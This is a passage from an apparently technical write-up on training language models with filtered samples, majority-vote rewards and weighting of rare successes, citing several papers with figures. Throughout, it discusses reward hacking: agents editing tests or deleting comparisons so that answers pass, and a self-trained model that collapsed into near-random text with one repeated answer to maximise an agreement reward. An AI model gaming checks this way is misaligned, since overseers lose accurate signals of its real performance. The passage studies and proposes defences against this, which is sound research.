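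PACE doesn't transfer directly to filtered-sample training. Fine-tuning Llama on the corrected solutions alone, without the failed attempts, lowered its accuracy from 17.9% to 11.0%. PACE also needs a known answer for the hint, which most software tasks don't have.

If the only goal is to reduce rare exploits, a floor on the number of successes can work better than a small sampling budget. Drawing 2 answers to each of the 1,000 prompts like B yields 2 exploits on average, and so does drawing 64 and requiring 2 successes. But if the model could solve 1,000 other prompts honestly 1% of the time, the small budget would keep only about 20 of those prompts, while the floor would keep about 135. The extra samples give better information about which successes are repeatable.

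### Easy prompts and majority answers

Training on the majority answer extends the idea of repeatability, because it can work without any verifier. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They trained it with RLOO, a policy gradient method, rewarding answers that matched the most common one.

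At first, rewarding agreement worked about as well as training on true answers. On two of three datasets, the peak accuracy was essentially the same. On DAPO, the hardest, the model reached about three quarters of the accuracy that true answers eventually gave, then collapsed after 400 to 600 steps, with its reward jumping as its accuracy fell. It had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem, which earned the maximum reward because the reward measured only agreement.

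A majority vote rejects rare errors well but fails against common ones. Suppose a share x of the model's answers contain the same mistake and the rest are correct. In a vote among 64 answers, the mistake almost never wins when x is 10%, wins about 5% of the time when x is 40%, and wins about 95% of the time when x is 60%. Once x exceeds 50%, each round of training on the winning answer makes the mistake more common.

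The tipping point can be much lower on hard prompts. When honest attempts fail, they tend to fail in different ways, so a mistake that makes up only 10% of the answers could still be the most common answer. An exploit that edits a test has no final answer to vote on, so a developer would first have to group the agent's attempts by what they did.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

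- They kept only the easiest third of DAPO, judged by the base model's pass rate or by the size of its majority. The model then trained for three passes without collapsing, and did about as well as one trained on true answers to the full dataset.
- They took the majority answers from the base model once and never updated them. This was stable and gave similar accuracy.
- They stopped training when accuracy fell on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding out 1% of the data was enough to find the peak.

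They explain the easy subset by suggesting that a model turns to a shortcut when the real task is too hard to learn. That fits the pattern in prompts A and B, where an exploit takes over only if there are no honest successes to compete with it. But a developer who ranks prompts by pass rate should make sure the successes are real, because a common exploit also makes a prompt look easy.

### The case for learning from rare successes

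All of these methods also slow down learning from rare honest solutions to hard problems, so some researchers give rare successes more weight.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After training with ordinary GRPO, the model solved more theorems than the original model when given up to 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given hundreds. GRPO had mostly reinforced proofs that were already likely, and it almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs.

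Their remedy ranks the G answers to a problem by probability, with rank 0 for the most likely, and changes the reward R to

r = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G).

An incorrect proof still gets zero. A correct one gets about 0.75 if it is the most likely answer in the group and nearly 1 if it is the least likely. The table shows how many of 9,600 theorems each model solved during one pass of training, with 32 attempts per theorem.

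| Training | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Higher reward for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| Both changes | 8,065 |

The last three runs also used a stronger KL penalty, which made little difference by itself. In a larger run with both changes, the share of held-out theorems solved within 128 attempts rose from 83.1% to 88.8%, but accuracy on the first attempt or two fell slightly.

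The row for two updates per batch supports the earlier account of how filtered-sample training loses its weighting. Training again on the same samples gave the unlikely proofs more influence, because GRPO stops raising an answer's probability once it has risen by a set amount, and the likely proofs reached that limit first. This added influence for unlikely samples helps with proofs, but it also makes a retained exploit dangerous.

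Giving less likely successes a larger reward is safe in Lean because the checker accepts essentially no false proofs. If the model could edit its own tests, the same reward would favour exploits. An exploit on prompt A contains at least one very unlikely step, so it would probably rank near the bottom by likelihood and receive about a third more reward than the most likely honest solution.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this danger by using the model's own samples only to measure difficulty. The model answers each question twice to estimate its pass rate, p̂, then trains on an expert's solution with weight 1 − p̂. Questions it fails both times get full weight, and questions it solves both times get none. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% on a mathematics benchmark before training, 57.4% after training with this method, and 52.2% after ordinary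 fine-tuning on the same solutions. A 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 24.2% with both methods. If a developer applied this weight to the model's own accepted answers, an exploit on prompt B would get about twice the weight of an honest solution on prompt A.

Penalizing wrong answers can also protect rare solutions without rewarding them more. *CoRPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of GRPO, cites experiments in which only penalizing wrong answers improved results at every number of attempts, while only reinforcing correct ones reduced variety. Filtered-sample training only reinforces correct answers, but adding penalties would not help on prompt B, where every failure is an honest attempt.

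Rarity alone can't distinguish a discovery from an exploit. A proof and an exploit that deletes a comparison, each sampled once in 1,000 attempts, have the same pass rate and may get the same token weights. Telling them apart requires knowing how reliable the verifier is.

As a rough calculation, suppose a developer would give up c rare honest solutions to keep out one false one. On hard prompts, where the model's honest success rate a is small, about a fraction a of all samples are honest solutions that get accepted, and about a fraction e are false ones that get accepted, where e is the verifier's false-positive rate. A prompt is worth keeping if a is greater than c × e, which means a pass rate above about (1 + c)e.

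If the false-positive rate e is 0.1% and one false answer does as much harm as 10 honest ones do good (c = 10), the floor should be about 1.1%. A floor of 4 in 64, or 6.25%, would make sense only if c were about 60. If e were 1%, that same floor would make sense with c at about 5. For Lean proofs, e is close to zero and no floor is needed.

A developer can therefore set a different floor for each type of task, but low floors require many samples. At a pass rate of 1.1%, it takes about 360 draws on average to see four successes. The developer also has to measure e on hard prompts by reading accepted answers.
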